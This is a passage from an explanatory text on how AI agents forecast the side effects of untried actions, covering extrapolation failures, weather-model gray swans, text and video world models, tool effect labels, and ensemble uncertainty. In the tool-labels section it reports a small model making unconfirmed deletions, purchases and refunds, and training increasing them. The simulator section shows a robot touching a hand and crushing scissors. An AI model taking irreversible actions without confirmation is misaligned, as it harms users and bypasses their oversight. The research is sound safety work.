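$L$ is hard to find because the steepest change in the records gives only a lower bound on it. In an invented example, robots have bumped into racks of the same type many times. The hardest bump tilted a rack by 8 degrees, and every rack rocked back upright. The final lean was zero after every bump, so the steepest change in the data is zero. A smooth extrapolation to a bump that tilts the rack by 16 degrees predicts a final lean of zero, but the rack actually falls over.

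One check is to withhold the most extreme records, such as all bumps above 5 degrees, and predict them from the rest. This is a better test than withholding records at random, because the model has to extrapolate, as it will in use. But in this example, a model that always predicts a final lean of zero gets every withheld record right, because those bumps are also below the tipping point.

The theory of dynamical systems describes the same problem in terms of *basins of attraction*. A basin is the set of starting points from which a system settles into the same long-run behavior. A rack has at least two basins, one from which it ends upright and one from which it ends on the floor. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) treats data from different basins as coming from different distributions, so a model trained on data from only one basin faces a distribution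 shift in the other. Models can generalize well from even short recordings of complicated, chaotic systems if there is only one long-run behavior to learn or if the data cover every basin. The paper notes that researchers in this field have overwhelmingly used systems with only one long-run behavior as benchmarks, so high scores on those benchmarks give little reason to trust a forecast across a tipping point.

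Forecasting a different quantity can help. The rack's final lean jumps from 0 to 90 degrees, but its greatest tilt during a bump rises steadily with the bump's force until the rack tips over. It is reasonable to assume that the greatest tilt varies smoothly, and an engineer who knows the angle at which the rack tips can compare the forecast with that angle.

### When a network falls back on the average

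Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a neural network's predictions often move toward a constant instead of continuing the trend in the data. That constant is close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a network trained to minimize squared error, that prediction is the average of the training outcomes.

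They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, using three ways of scoring errors, then tested them on inputs such as blurred photographs, sketches, and skin images from patients in other countries. The less the test data resembled the training data, the closer the predictions tended to be to the constant. Their explanation is that a trained network's later layers respond mainly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input produces weaker signals in those layers, so the output is dominated by the fixed terms that the network adds for every input, which add up to roughly the average.

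Reverting to the average could be dangerous for an impact penalty. The earlier auxiliary task is worth 10 while the rack stands and 0 once it has fallen. Suppose a network learned these values from 1,000 recorded actions, and the rack was down after 20 of them. The average value is then 9.8. If the prediction for the shortcut reverts to that average, the penalty is $|9.8 - 10| = 0.2$, although it should be 10. A safe untried action also gets 0.2, so the penalty no longer distinguishes it from the shortcut.

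If the records contain no falls, the average is 10 and the penalty is zero. The more careful the robot was in the past, the more reassuring its forecasts for unfamiliar actions become. Something similar could happen in a world model that predicts how much each object moves. Racks hardly ever move in the records, so their average movement is close to zero, and the model would forecast that an unfamiliar action leaves the rack where it is.

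Predicting a range of outcomes instead of a single value only partly solves the problem. Kang and colleagues also tested networks that output a mean and a standard deviation, and on unfamiliar inputs the standard deviation tended to grow toward that of the whole training set. In the example with 20 falls, the training set's standard deviation is 1.4. The true value of 0 would then lie seven standard deviations below the predicted 9.8, which is practically impossible under a bell curve.

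Reversion can also make an agent more cautious. In one experiment, a system earned 1 point for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for a wrong answer and got 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot (-4) = -3.5$. As the images got noisier, the predictions of a network trained to predict these rewards drifted toward $-3.5$ for every class, so the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The method worked because the researchers could calculate the penalty for every wrong answer, which put plenty of failures into the training data, whereas examples of fallen racks are harder to collect in a warehouse.

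Predictions don't always revert to the average. When Kang and colleagues used images designed to fool the network, its predictions moved away from the average. Another network, which estimated people's ages, gave higher estimates as they added speckled noise to the photographs, perhaps because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues don't yet know exactly when reversion occurs, and they leave its effects on multistep decisions to later work. The figures for the rack therefore illustrate a possible failure, but they don't predict how any particular robot will behave.

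### Known physics and unprecedented storms

A law of physics can justify a forecast far beyond the records. For example, a free-standing rack tips once its center of mass passes over the edge of its base. If the center of mass is 1.2 meters up and 0.3 meters from the edge, the rack tips at $\arctan(0.3/1.2)$, or about 14 degrees, which an engineer can calculate without ever seeing a rack fall. But the inputs have to be correct. If workers move heavy goods to the upper shelves and the center of mass rises to 1.8 meters, the rack tips at 9.5 degrees, and a previously harmless bump could bring it down. Checking such a forecast requires measuring the load and the base, and confirming that the formula applies, since a rack bolted to the floor behaves differently.

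Weather forecasting is a good test of whether a network trained on enough data learns such laws by itself, because the data are extensive and the physics is well understood. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then takes each prediction as the input for the next. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

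To create gray swans, the researchers took weather records for 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 storms. It also reduced the data by a quarter. They trained one version of the model on the remaining data. For comparison, they trained a second on all the data and a third on data with a quarter of the samples removed at random but every strong storm kept. For two more versions, they removed strong storms from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times, for 25 models in total, and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

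The versions trained with strong storms forecast the 20 test storms fairly well, although they somewhat underestimated the intensity. The version trained without strong storms failed. Its storms almost stopped strengthening near the 988 cutoff, and its typical forecast barely went below 980, whereas a Category 5 storm in these data is below 970. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. This is similar to reversion, except that the predictions returned to the edge of the training range rather than to its average. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

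Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others at predicting global weather, weaker tropical storms, and storm paths. A robot's model could likewise predict thousands of ordinary drives accurately and still fail to predict a falling rack.

The training data for this version included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but they did not help, apparently because different processes drive them. Strong storms from another tropical ocean did help. The version whose training data lacked strong storms only from the western Pacific predicted that all 13 test storms there would strengthen, and for 3 of them it did about as well as the version trained on everything. By analogy, a few records of similar racks falling in another warehouse may be more useful than thousands of uneventful drives past this one, provided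 the racks fall for similar reasons and don't just look alike.

Sun and colleagues then checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical law. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately balance the forces from air pressure and the Earth's rotation. The training data followed this law, but the forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometers of the storm's center. This happened even when the model had trained on all the data and predicted the storm's strength well, so it had made accurate predictions without learning the law. Building the law into the model might not help with unprecedented storms, because the version that succeeded violated it about as much as the one that failed. The researchers consider it more promising to generate strong storms with a physics-based model and add them to the training data. An engineer could similarly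 add simulated falling racks, but the forecast would then be only as good as the simulation.

FourCastNet is older than the best current weather models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three leading models on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational AI models outperformed the European physics-based ensemble in several respects, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But the evaluation used finished models, and nobody had first removed strong storms from their training data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, which found that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking weather in general.

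### Familiar parts in new combinations

Many untried actions consist entirely of familiar parts. The robot has turned left, carried bins and driven over concrete, and the shortcut may just combine these in a new way. If each part behaves as it did before, the robot can predict the result of the combination.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *AnyGoal*, using world models trained on recordings of skilled behavior in four simulated tasks. They created eight new tasks with the same physics. They checked that the individual positions and actions in each new task were within the range of the training data, but many combinations of them were rare or absent. In the training task Push-T, for example, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In the new task Avoid-T, the agent has to move around without touching the block.

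Some of the models learned from images. Others received the true positions of the relevant objects, so any errors came from predicting motion, not from interpreting images. The table shows results for one model that received true positions. Errors are for predictions five simulation steps ahead, and success means that a planner using the model reached the goal.

| Training task and new task | Is contact with objects central? | Prediction error compared with the training task | Planning success, training task to new task |
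|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T to Avoid-T | No | 1.2 times | 93% to 100% |
| Insert-Peg to Avoid-Peg | No | 1.5 times | 74% to 92% |
| Cube to Cube-Hop | No | 14 times | 30% to 95% |
| Push-T to Stack-T | Yes | 476 times | 93% to 71% |
| Insert-Peg to Extract-Peg | Yes | 54 times | 74% to 17% |
| Cube to Cube-Diagonal | Yes | 940 times | 30% to 19% |

The largest ratios look worse than they are, because the errors on Push-T and Cube were tiny to begin with. Still, the model could usually recombine free movements well enough for planning, but not movements in which objects push against each other. Planning also tolerates larger errors than a forecast of side effects, which has to be right about the route the robot actually takes. On Cube-Hop, the error rose 14-fold and the planner still did better, because there are many ways to move through empty space and it needs to find only one.

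One model that learned from images succeeded on 85% of Push-T episodes but only 27% of Avoid-T episodes, while another succeeded on 85% of episodes in both tasks.

Nam and colleagues also identified a way for a model to forecast the result of a different action from the one it was given. In the Push-T recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves toward it, so a network can predict what happens next accurately from the state alone, without using the action it receives as input. To test for this, the researchers kept the state fixed, substituted other actions, and measured how much the model's internal predictions changed. The predictions changed less in regions where the skilled agent had nearly always done the same thing. The warehouse robot has turned onto the long route at the same junction 400 times. If its model is given the action of driving straight on, it may still predict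 the result of turning, in which the rack stays up.

Nam and colleagues also work out conditions under which recombination is justified. They divide the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Within a regime $r$, each quantity $k$ that the model predicts depends on only a few inputs. Let $\mathcal{U}_{k,r}^{\text{train}}$ be the values of those inputs that occur in training and $\mathcal{U}_{k,r}^{\text{new}}$ the values that the new task requires. A new combination is safe to predict if

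$$\mathcal{U}_{k,r}^{\text{new}} \subseteq \mathcal{U}_{k,r}^{\text{train}} \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } r,$$

provided that the model has learned each relationship correctly and can tell which regime applies. The overall situation may then be new, but no individual relationship has to extend beyond its data.

The same shortcut can pass this test for one effect and fail it for another. The robot's stopping distance depends on its speed, its load and the floor. The 400 drives may cover all three, so it is reasonable to forecast where the robot will stop, even in an aisle it has never entered. Whether the rack falls depends on what happens once it begins to tip, which is a separate regime that the robot has no data from.

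### Causal structure

The condition above requires knowing which inputs matter for which quantity. A causal model is meant to capture this by representing the world as a set of variables, each with its own rule and a short list of direct causes. An action sets one variable to a chosen value, and the consequences spread through the rules for the others. If the rules are correct, they can also predict what happens when an agent sets two variables at once, even if the data contain only one change at a time.

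In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested this in seven artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables, where the true causes were known. The training data never included an action on two variables. A planner simulated each of six candidate actions for three steps, rejected any predicted to push a safety variable past a limit, and declined to act if none remained. Madapathi scored the rate of unsafe actions on a scale where 0 is the rate when planning with the true equations and 1 is the rate when assuming that actions change nothing.

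On the untried two-variable actions in the 10-variable systems, the causal model scored 0.18 and the best ordinary network scored 0.28. If planning with the true equations led to unsafe actions 10% of the time, and assuming no change did so 33% of the time, these scores would correspond to unsafe actions about 14% and 16% of the time. The planner made the ordinary network's task easier by overwriting the variables that the action set, so the network only had to predict the consequences. For one-variable actions, which occurred in training, the difference in those systems was within the noise. The causal model was better mainly in the larger systems and where the agent had to combine things it had learned separately.

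The causal model's advantage depended on having the right variables. When it had to invent its own variables from the observations, it scored 0.73, worse than any of the ordinary networks. An action on an observed variable then no longer matched a change in the corresponding invented one. The systems also suited the causal model unusually well, since they followed the kind of rules it assumed. Even when Madapathi supplied the correct list of causes, the model scored 0.16, because it still had to estimate each rule from noisy data.

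An earlier version of the study claimed that the causal model reduced unsafe actions 36-fold compared with a Transformer, a common type of neural network. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the causal model had learned no causal links. The unsafe actions in the test also used values between 1.6 and 2.5, outside the training range of $-1.5$ to 1.5. When the unsafe values were moved inside that range, the Transformer's rate of unsafe actions dropped from 15.6% to 2.0%. Most of its failures therefore came from extrapolating to larger values, not from getting causal links wrong.

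A causal model learned from the warehouse records could fail at the tipping point for a similar reason. Methods like this one remove links that don't improve predictions, to keep the list of causes short. In all the recorded drives, the rack stood still whatever the robot did, so a link from the robot to the rack would not improve predictions. The method would remove that link, and the model would then predict that nothing the robot does can affect the rack.

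The records may also mislead if an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the result. Suppose human drivers have used the shortcut, but only on days when they could see that the rack was empty. If the load wasn't recorded, the shortcut looks safe for every load. One way to discover this is to ask the drivers how they chose their route. Another is to withhold all records of some combination of actions and test whether the model predicts the results, as long as the withheld cases include the kind of effect that matters.

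### A checklist for one proposed action

For the shortcut, someone reviewing the forecast could go through these steps:

1. Write the side effect as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the rack fall?", and make sure the model's state includes what is needed to answer it.
2. Count the trials of this action in comparable situations. If there are $n$ trials and no falls, the highest plausible fall probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. If there are none, continue.
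3. Name the assumption that connects the nearest records to this action, and state which quantity it applies to. The robot's stopping distance and the rack's stability need separate answers.
4. Look for a threshold between the records and the action, such as first contact or a tipping angle. If there is one, find data from beyond it or measure what a physical calculation needs.
5. Remove the most similar known accidents from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it predicts them. Good average accuracy is no substitute.
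6. Give the model a different action in the same state. If the forecast hardly changes, or is close to the average of the training data, find out why before using it.

With data from only the 400 drives on the long route, the forecast for the shortcut fails at step 4. Inspecting the rack to find out its load and whether it is bolted down could change that result. Until then, the robot should treat the effect on the rack as unknown, even if its model predicts zero impact.

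## Using language and video models trained on other people's experience

The warehouse robot's records contain nothing about falling racks, but people have knocked over racks in other warehouses, and some have described or filmed it. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its training data include manuals, accident reports and forum posts by people who deleted the wrong file, so it can often forecast the result of an action that the agent using it has never taken.

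An action can therefore be new to the agent but routine for people, such as deleting a folder on a computer. However, a familiar action in a new situation is also untried, and nobody has deleted this particular folder on this particular computer. Other people's experience helps only as far as their situations resemble the agent's, and the resemblance is hard to check. A designer can count 400 drives on the long route, but can't easily count how often a language model's training data describe an action in comparable circumstances. Those descriptions are also incomplete, because people don't report harm that they never noticed or never traced to its cause.

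### Proposing, predicting and choosing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define a text world model as one that describes the predicted state in text. The text might be a web page, the output of a command or a person's reply. Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your World Model*, tested a simple way for an agent to use such a model:

1. The agent reads the current observation and proposes five actions.
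2. The world model predicts the next observation for each action.
3. The agent rates each predicted observation from 1 to 10.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest rating.

A software agent that has to free 20 GB on an office computer might predict that emptying the trash frees 3 GB and rate that outcome 4, then predict that deleting an old folder frees 24 GB and rate that 9. If deleting the folder would also break another program, the rating drops only when the agent predicts the breakage and counts it as bad. To apply an impact penalty, the agent could also forecast the result of doing nothing and compare the forecast for each action with it.

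The simplest text world model is an ordinary language model with suitable instructions. Developers can also fine-tune it (train it further) on recorded actions and their results, or let it look up relevant records or documents while forecasting. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with command lines, websites, phones and other software. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) does something similar for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, partly because some edits and deletions cannot be undone.

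Li and colleagues report that fine-tuned models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in two structured text environments. If errors were independent, a 20-step forecast would be correct at every step only about 82% of the time, since $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. Web pages are harder to predict because a page can run to thousands of words, while a typical action changes only a few items. Many web models therefore predict only the changes. This saves work, but someone reading the list of changes can't tell whether the model missed a side effect or there was none.

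### A folder that another program uses

In this invented case, the 24 GB folder is called "old_cache", and nobody has opened it for weeks. An invoicing program reads its templates from the folder at the end of each month. The agent's forecast for deleting the folder combines general knowledge with facts about this computer:

| Possible effect | What general knowledge covers | What depends on this computer |
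|---|---|---|
| The files disappear from the folder | How the delete command works | Whether the agent has permission to delete them |
| The disk gains 24 GB | Deleting files usually frees space | Whether the trash or a system snapshot still holds them |
| Another program fails | Programs often stop when their files are missing | Whether any program reads this folder |
| The failure appears weeks later | Some programs run on a schedule | When the invoicing program next runs |
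| The damage is permanent | A backup can restore deleted files | Whether a recent backup includes this folder |

General knowledge mostly provides rules such as "if a program needs these files, deleting them will break it". It doesn't show whether a program needs these particular files. If one in fifty folders with the same name matters to another program, a forecast of a 2% chance of harm is right on average. If the penalty for breaking the invoicing program is 1,000, the expected penalty is 20, which the agent may well accept. Searching the program's settings for the folder's path could reveal that this deletion would break the program and incur the full penalty of 1,000.

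The Qwen Team's description of a language world model makes the limitation precise. The predicted observation is

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f(c, h_t, a_t),$$

where $c$ is the description given to the model at the start, $h_t$ is the history of actions and observations, and $a_t$ is the proposed action. Imagine two computers that differ only in whether the invoicing program uses the folder. If neither $c$ nor $h_t$ mentions this, the model gives the same forecast for both, however much it has read. The Qwen Team's starting descriptions list such things as the operating system, installed packages and free disk space. In one of their examples, the computer has only 2 GB free, so the installation of a large package downloads normally and then fails while unpacking.

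The model's general knowledge is still useful for deciding what to look up, such as which programs have the folder open, which settings files contain its path, and which jobs are scheduled. Checking open files alone would miss the invoicing program for most of the month. Madapathi gives a similar example in which an agent changes the structure of a database and the harm appears one or two steps later. A causal model could trace such a chain, but it too would need the information that this program depends on this folder.

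### Adding documentation

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written instructions can supply facts that a language model lacks. Three language models first read a description of a screen and an action, then chose which of two similar screens came next. They were right 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they had to plan a whole task, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the correct procedure, according to another language model that compared the plans with a tutorial. When the models were given retrieved tutorials, 85% to 95% matched. Part of this gain may be copying, because the retrieved text could contain the same procedure that the judge used as its answer key.

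A better test is whether agents complete more tasks. The R-WoM system retrieves tutorials, imagines several steps for each candidate action, and ranks the imagined futures against one another. Mei and colleagues compared it with agents that had only tutorials or only forecasts, on 87 desktop tasks and 113 website tasks for which tutorials were available. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were:

| Help given to the agent | Desktop tasks completed | Website tasks completed |
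|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Forecasts only, from an earlier method | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Forecasts based on tutorials | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On the desktop tasks, tutorials helped only when the agent also used them to make forecasts. In another experiment, the researchers generated tutorials from about 2,000 recorded runs on other tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45.8% of desktop tasks without help, 46.4% with forecasts alone and 49.3% with R-WoM, so the benefit was smaller.

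Without tutorials, success leveled off or declined once the agent imagined more than two steps ahead, and with tutorials it peaked at around three. But the invoicing program may fail only after thousands of unrelated actions. A published tutorial also covers how a program works for everybody, so it wouldn't include the fact that someone in this office moved the templates into "old_cache". The agent would need the office's own notes or settings to learn that.

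### When correct forecasts do not help

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed forecasting errors by letting agents try any action in an exact copy of the environment and see the result before acting. They tested nine models that process both text and images, with and without this option, on four kinds of simulated tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes into place.

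Access to correct forecasts lowered average success rates for six models, raised them for two and left one unchanged. Llama 4 Maverick dropped from 35% to 27%, while GPT-5 rose from 47% to 48% and GPT-5-mini from 41% to 43%. Some gains on individual tasks were larger, such as GPT-5's rise from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake.

The agents differed greatly in how often they used the copy. GPT-5 used it at least once in 21% of tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick in almost all of them. Some agents kept replanning without making progress, repeated the same actions or misread the simulated results. Agents that ran more simulations tended to fail more often, although harder tasks may have caused both. When the researchers instructed the agents to simulate every action first, average performance fell on all four tasks, and it fell by more than when simulation was optional.

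GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were the newest models in the test, so this problem may shrink as models improve. Qian and colleagues also report that agents often simulate only the action they already favor, to confirm it, which matters for side effects. They recommend simulating several possibilities instead.

Ashok and colleagues' procedure makes the agent compare five actions every time, but the forecasts come from a learned model and can be wrong. They tested it on all 20 combinations of four language models and five text environments. The table shows results for the strongest agent, Gemma-4-31B, scaled so that 1 is the reward it would get with perfect forecasts.

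| Environment | No forecasts | Forecasts without extra training | Fine-tuned forecasts | Forecasts with retrieved records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| A bluffing game (Chameleon) | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Negotiation (Sotopia) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

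General knowledge alone made this agent worse in four environments and no better in the fifth, though it helped some weaker agents, such as Mistral-7B, which rose from 0 to 0.30 on the household tasks. Records from the environment made the forecasts much more useful. Fine-tuning on them gave a higher reward than retrieving them in 15 of the 20 combinations. A hybrid, fine-tuned to use retrieved records, did best in 17 of them and reached 77% of the reward available with perfect forecasts, compared with 60% for the next-best method.

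More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better decisions. In text adventures and negotiation, forecasts made with retrieved records were slightly more accurate on average than those from fine-tuned models, but led to less reward. For Gemma-4-31B in the bluffing game, a few random examples produced an accuracy score of 4.16 out of 10 and a reward of 0.41, whereas fine-tuning produced 3.83 and 0.73. A forecast can rank the actions correctly even if most of its wording is wrong, and it can describe 200 files correctly but omit the one error message that should have stopped a deletion.

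Retrieval can also bring up the wrong precedent. In the two environments where Ashok and colleagues measured this, the five retrieved records included the most helpful one less than 70% of the time. Searching first for similar situations and only then for similar actions worked better in three of the four environments they tested. This makes sense for the folder, because a thousand records of people deleting a folder called "old_cache" are poor evidence if no other program used those folders.

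The records were most useful when they included unusual actions. Fine-tuning worked best when the agent collecting the data explored 75% of the time, and retrieval worked best when it explored 50% of the time. Exploration is harmless in a text adventure but may cause harm on an office computer. The rewards in this comparison measured only success at the task or game, so an agent could score well despite causing side effects.

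### Asking the model to write down how the world works

A language model can also write an explicit world model as a program that lists the possible states, actions and consequences. A planner can then calculate what remains reachable after each action, as relative reachability requires. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write such programs for nine simple games. Of the 135 attempts, 134 passed checks for errors such as probabilities that did not add up to 1, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the researchers' own version.

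The average match was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score combines how much of the reference structure a program reproduced with how much of the program's structure was supported by the reference. The main problem was that programs added structure the reference did not contain. Some mismatches may be harmless, because a program can split one situation into several states and still describe it correctly. The models also ran with their reasoning mode turned off. Even so, a program that runs without errors may describe the wrong situation, and an impact penalty calculated exactly from that program would then be wrong.

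### Declared effects instead of guessed ones

For many software actions, the developer knows in advance whether they can be undone and can say so in the tool's description. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office and an online shop in which every tool has one of four labels. "Pure" tools only calculate, "read" tools look something up, "write" tools make a correctable change, and "destructive" tools do something that cannot be undone. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may read it. Before using a destructive tool, the agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it. Because the labels are explicit, a program can check for violations by replaying the agent's actions, without another model's judgment.

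Before training, the small language model Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed deletions and other irreversible changes in 498 office tasks. Training on similar tasks all but eliminated them. The researchers then tested the model in the shop, whose tools it had never seen:

| Version of the model | Unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds in 547 shop tasks | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
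| Before training | 7 | 74.4% |
| Trained on office tasks | 24 | 82.6% |
| Same, with effect labels visible and some tools renamed | 19 | 83.9% |
| Trained on office tasks and on declining requests that no tool fits | 64 | 73.9% |

Training made the model more capable with unfamiliar tools but less careful with them. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that it had learned to ask before using particular tools, not before irreversible actions in general. Showing it the labels helped only a little, and the drop from 24 to 19 may be due to chance. All the models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models may follow such labels better. An outside program can also block any tool labeled "destructive" until the user confirms, whatever the model predicts.

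The labels can be unreliable or too general. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, lets developers label tools as read-only or destructive, but it comes with a warning against relying on these labels for security. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 census of 98,291 tools, in which Trofimov and Novikov found that such labels are common but too coarse to describe what a tool does. For example, "destructive" is a correct label for a delete command, but it doesn't show whether the folder contains old thumbnails or invoice templates.

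Their simulated tools also declare which resources they read and write, which is closer to what is needed in the folder case. If the invoicing program declared that it reads "old_cache", software could detect the conflict by comparing two lists, without a forecast. But every program on the computer would need an accurate, current declaration, and the study covers only the agent's own tools.

### Filming the future

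For physical actions, a video model can replace the language model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) started with Veo 2, a video model trained on a large collection of general videos, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Given the current camera images and a sequence of planned arm positions, the resulting model generates a video of what happens next. The team used it to test programs controlling a two-armed robot and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

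The first comparison covered eight versions of the control program, five tasks such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each 8-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates were lower than the real rates, but they ranked the eight versions accurately.

The researchers then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, toys or colored backgrounds to the scenes, and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best control program, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would affect success least and having to handle a new object would affect it most, with a new background in between. Across these conditions, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The videos also showed that some attempts failed because the robot reached for a familiar banana when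 told to pick up an unfamiliar brush.

An impact penalty weighs the size of the harm against the reward, so a correct ranking isn't enough. The simulator can also underestimate harm despite its low success rates. If the simulated robot fails to grasp an object that the real one would pick up, the video can't show the real robot dropping it.

For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes in which the danger depended on what the robot did. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated robot touched the hand. In another, the robot had to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it, and it closed the lid without moving them. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

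These two cases show that a video model can reveal a real danger before anyone is exposed to it, but measuring how often it misses one would require real trials of scenes in which it predicted no harm. The forecasts were also mainly about where the robot would move. The video showed the lid closing on the scissors, but a person inferred that the screen might break.

The simulator still has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Whether a rack falls also depends on contact. Given a picture of the shortcut, a video model might show the rack rocking and settling, or falling, since its training videos may include both. But if the bolts at the base are out of view, a secured rack and a loose one look the same in the picture. An 8-second video would also miss a fall that happens a minute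 after the robot nudges the rack.

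## Estimating the model's error and testing the estimate

A forecast for the shortcut is more useful with an estimate of how wrong it might be. The robot needs that estimate before it acts, so it can't compare the forecast with the result. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate this error using only the model and its training data. The most common is to train several models and measure how much their forecasts differ.

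### How an ensemble works

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. In the usual version, a deep ensemble, the networks share one design and one set of records, but each starts from different random weights and trains on the records in a different order. A bootstrap ensemble also gives each network its own random sample of the records. The networks should make similar forecasts where the records determine the answer. Elsewhere, their forecasts depend partly on those random choices and tend to differ more.

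*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard formulas. If $M$ models make forecasts $\hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_M$ for action $a$ in state $s$, their mean and disagreement are

$$\mu(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat f_m(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\| \hat f_m(s,a) - \mu(s,a) \big\|^2.$$

Suppose five models forecast that the rack will tilt by 2, 3, 4, 9 and 12 degrees when the robot takes the shortcut. The mean is 6 and the disagreement is $(16 + 9 + 4 + 9 + 36)/5 = 14.8$. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 3.8 degrees.

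Each network can also output a variance, its estimate of how much the result will vary between trials. The average of these predicted variances is meant to capture chance (aleatoric uncertainty), and the disagreement between the means is meant to capture ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). The two add up to the total variance of the combined forecast. Most of the total should come from the predicted variances on the long route, but from the disagreement on the shortcut.

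### Distance from the data and predicted error

A simpler idea is to measure how unfamiliar the situation is. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the error from the average distance to the $k$ most similar records:

$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{(s_i,a_i) \in \mathrm{NN}_k(s,a)} d\big((s,a),(s_i,a_i)\big).$$

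The error estimate depends on the distance $d$. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because a change in lighting alters every pixel while a missing bolt alters only a few. Tennenholtz and Mannor instead count two situations as far apart if the model's predicted next state changes a lot on the way from one to the other. Their distance therefore reflects consequences, but only those the model has learned to predict.

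One can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that this can detect systematic errors that the other estimates miss. But the second model needs examples of such errors, and like the first model, it has to extrapolate to the shortcut.

| Estimate | What it captures | How it can fail on an untried action |
|---|---|---|
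| Predicted variance | Chance, mixed with some of the model's own errors | The network may carry over the variance of familiar actions |
| Ensemble disagreement | The part of ignorance that makes separately trained models differ | All the models make the same mistake |
| Distance from the data | How unfamiliar the situation and action are | A small difference, such as a missing bolt, changes the outcome |
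| Predicted error | Any error that resembles past errors | No past error resembles this one |

### The 2021 comparison with true error

By 2021, offline reinforcement learning methods used several estimates of a model's error, but researchers had hardly compared them. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) calculated six of these estimates from the same kind of ensemble. They used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah, which runs on two legs, and Hopper, which hops on one. The simulator showed what would have happened, so they could compare each estimate with the model's true error.

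In the first test, they trained models on records of one behavior, such as random movement, and tested them on records of another, such as skilled running. The second test was closer to how an agent would use the model. They trained policies inside the model with no penalty for uncertainty, selected those whose results the model overestimated most, and replayed each predicted step in the simulator.

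The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and true error. A value of 1 means the estimate put the predictions in exactly the right order, from most to least accurate, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one.

| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other behavior | Hopper, other behavior | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
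| Variance of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Largest difference between two models | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
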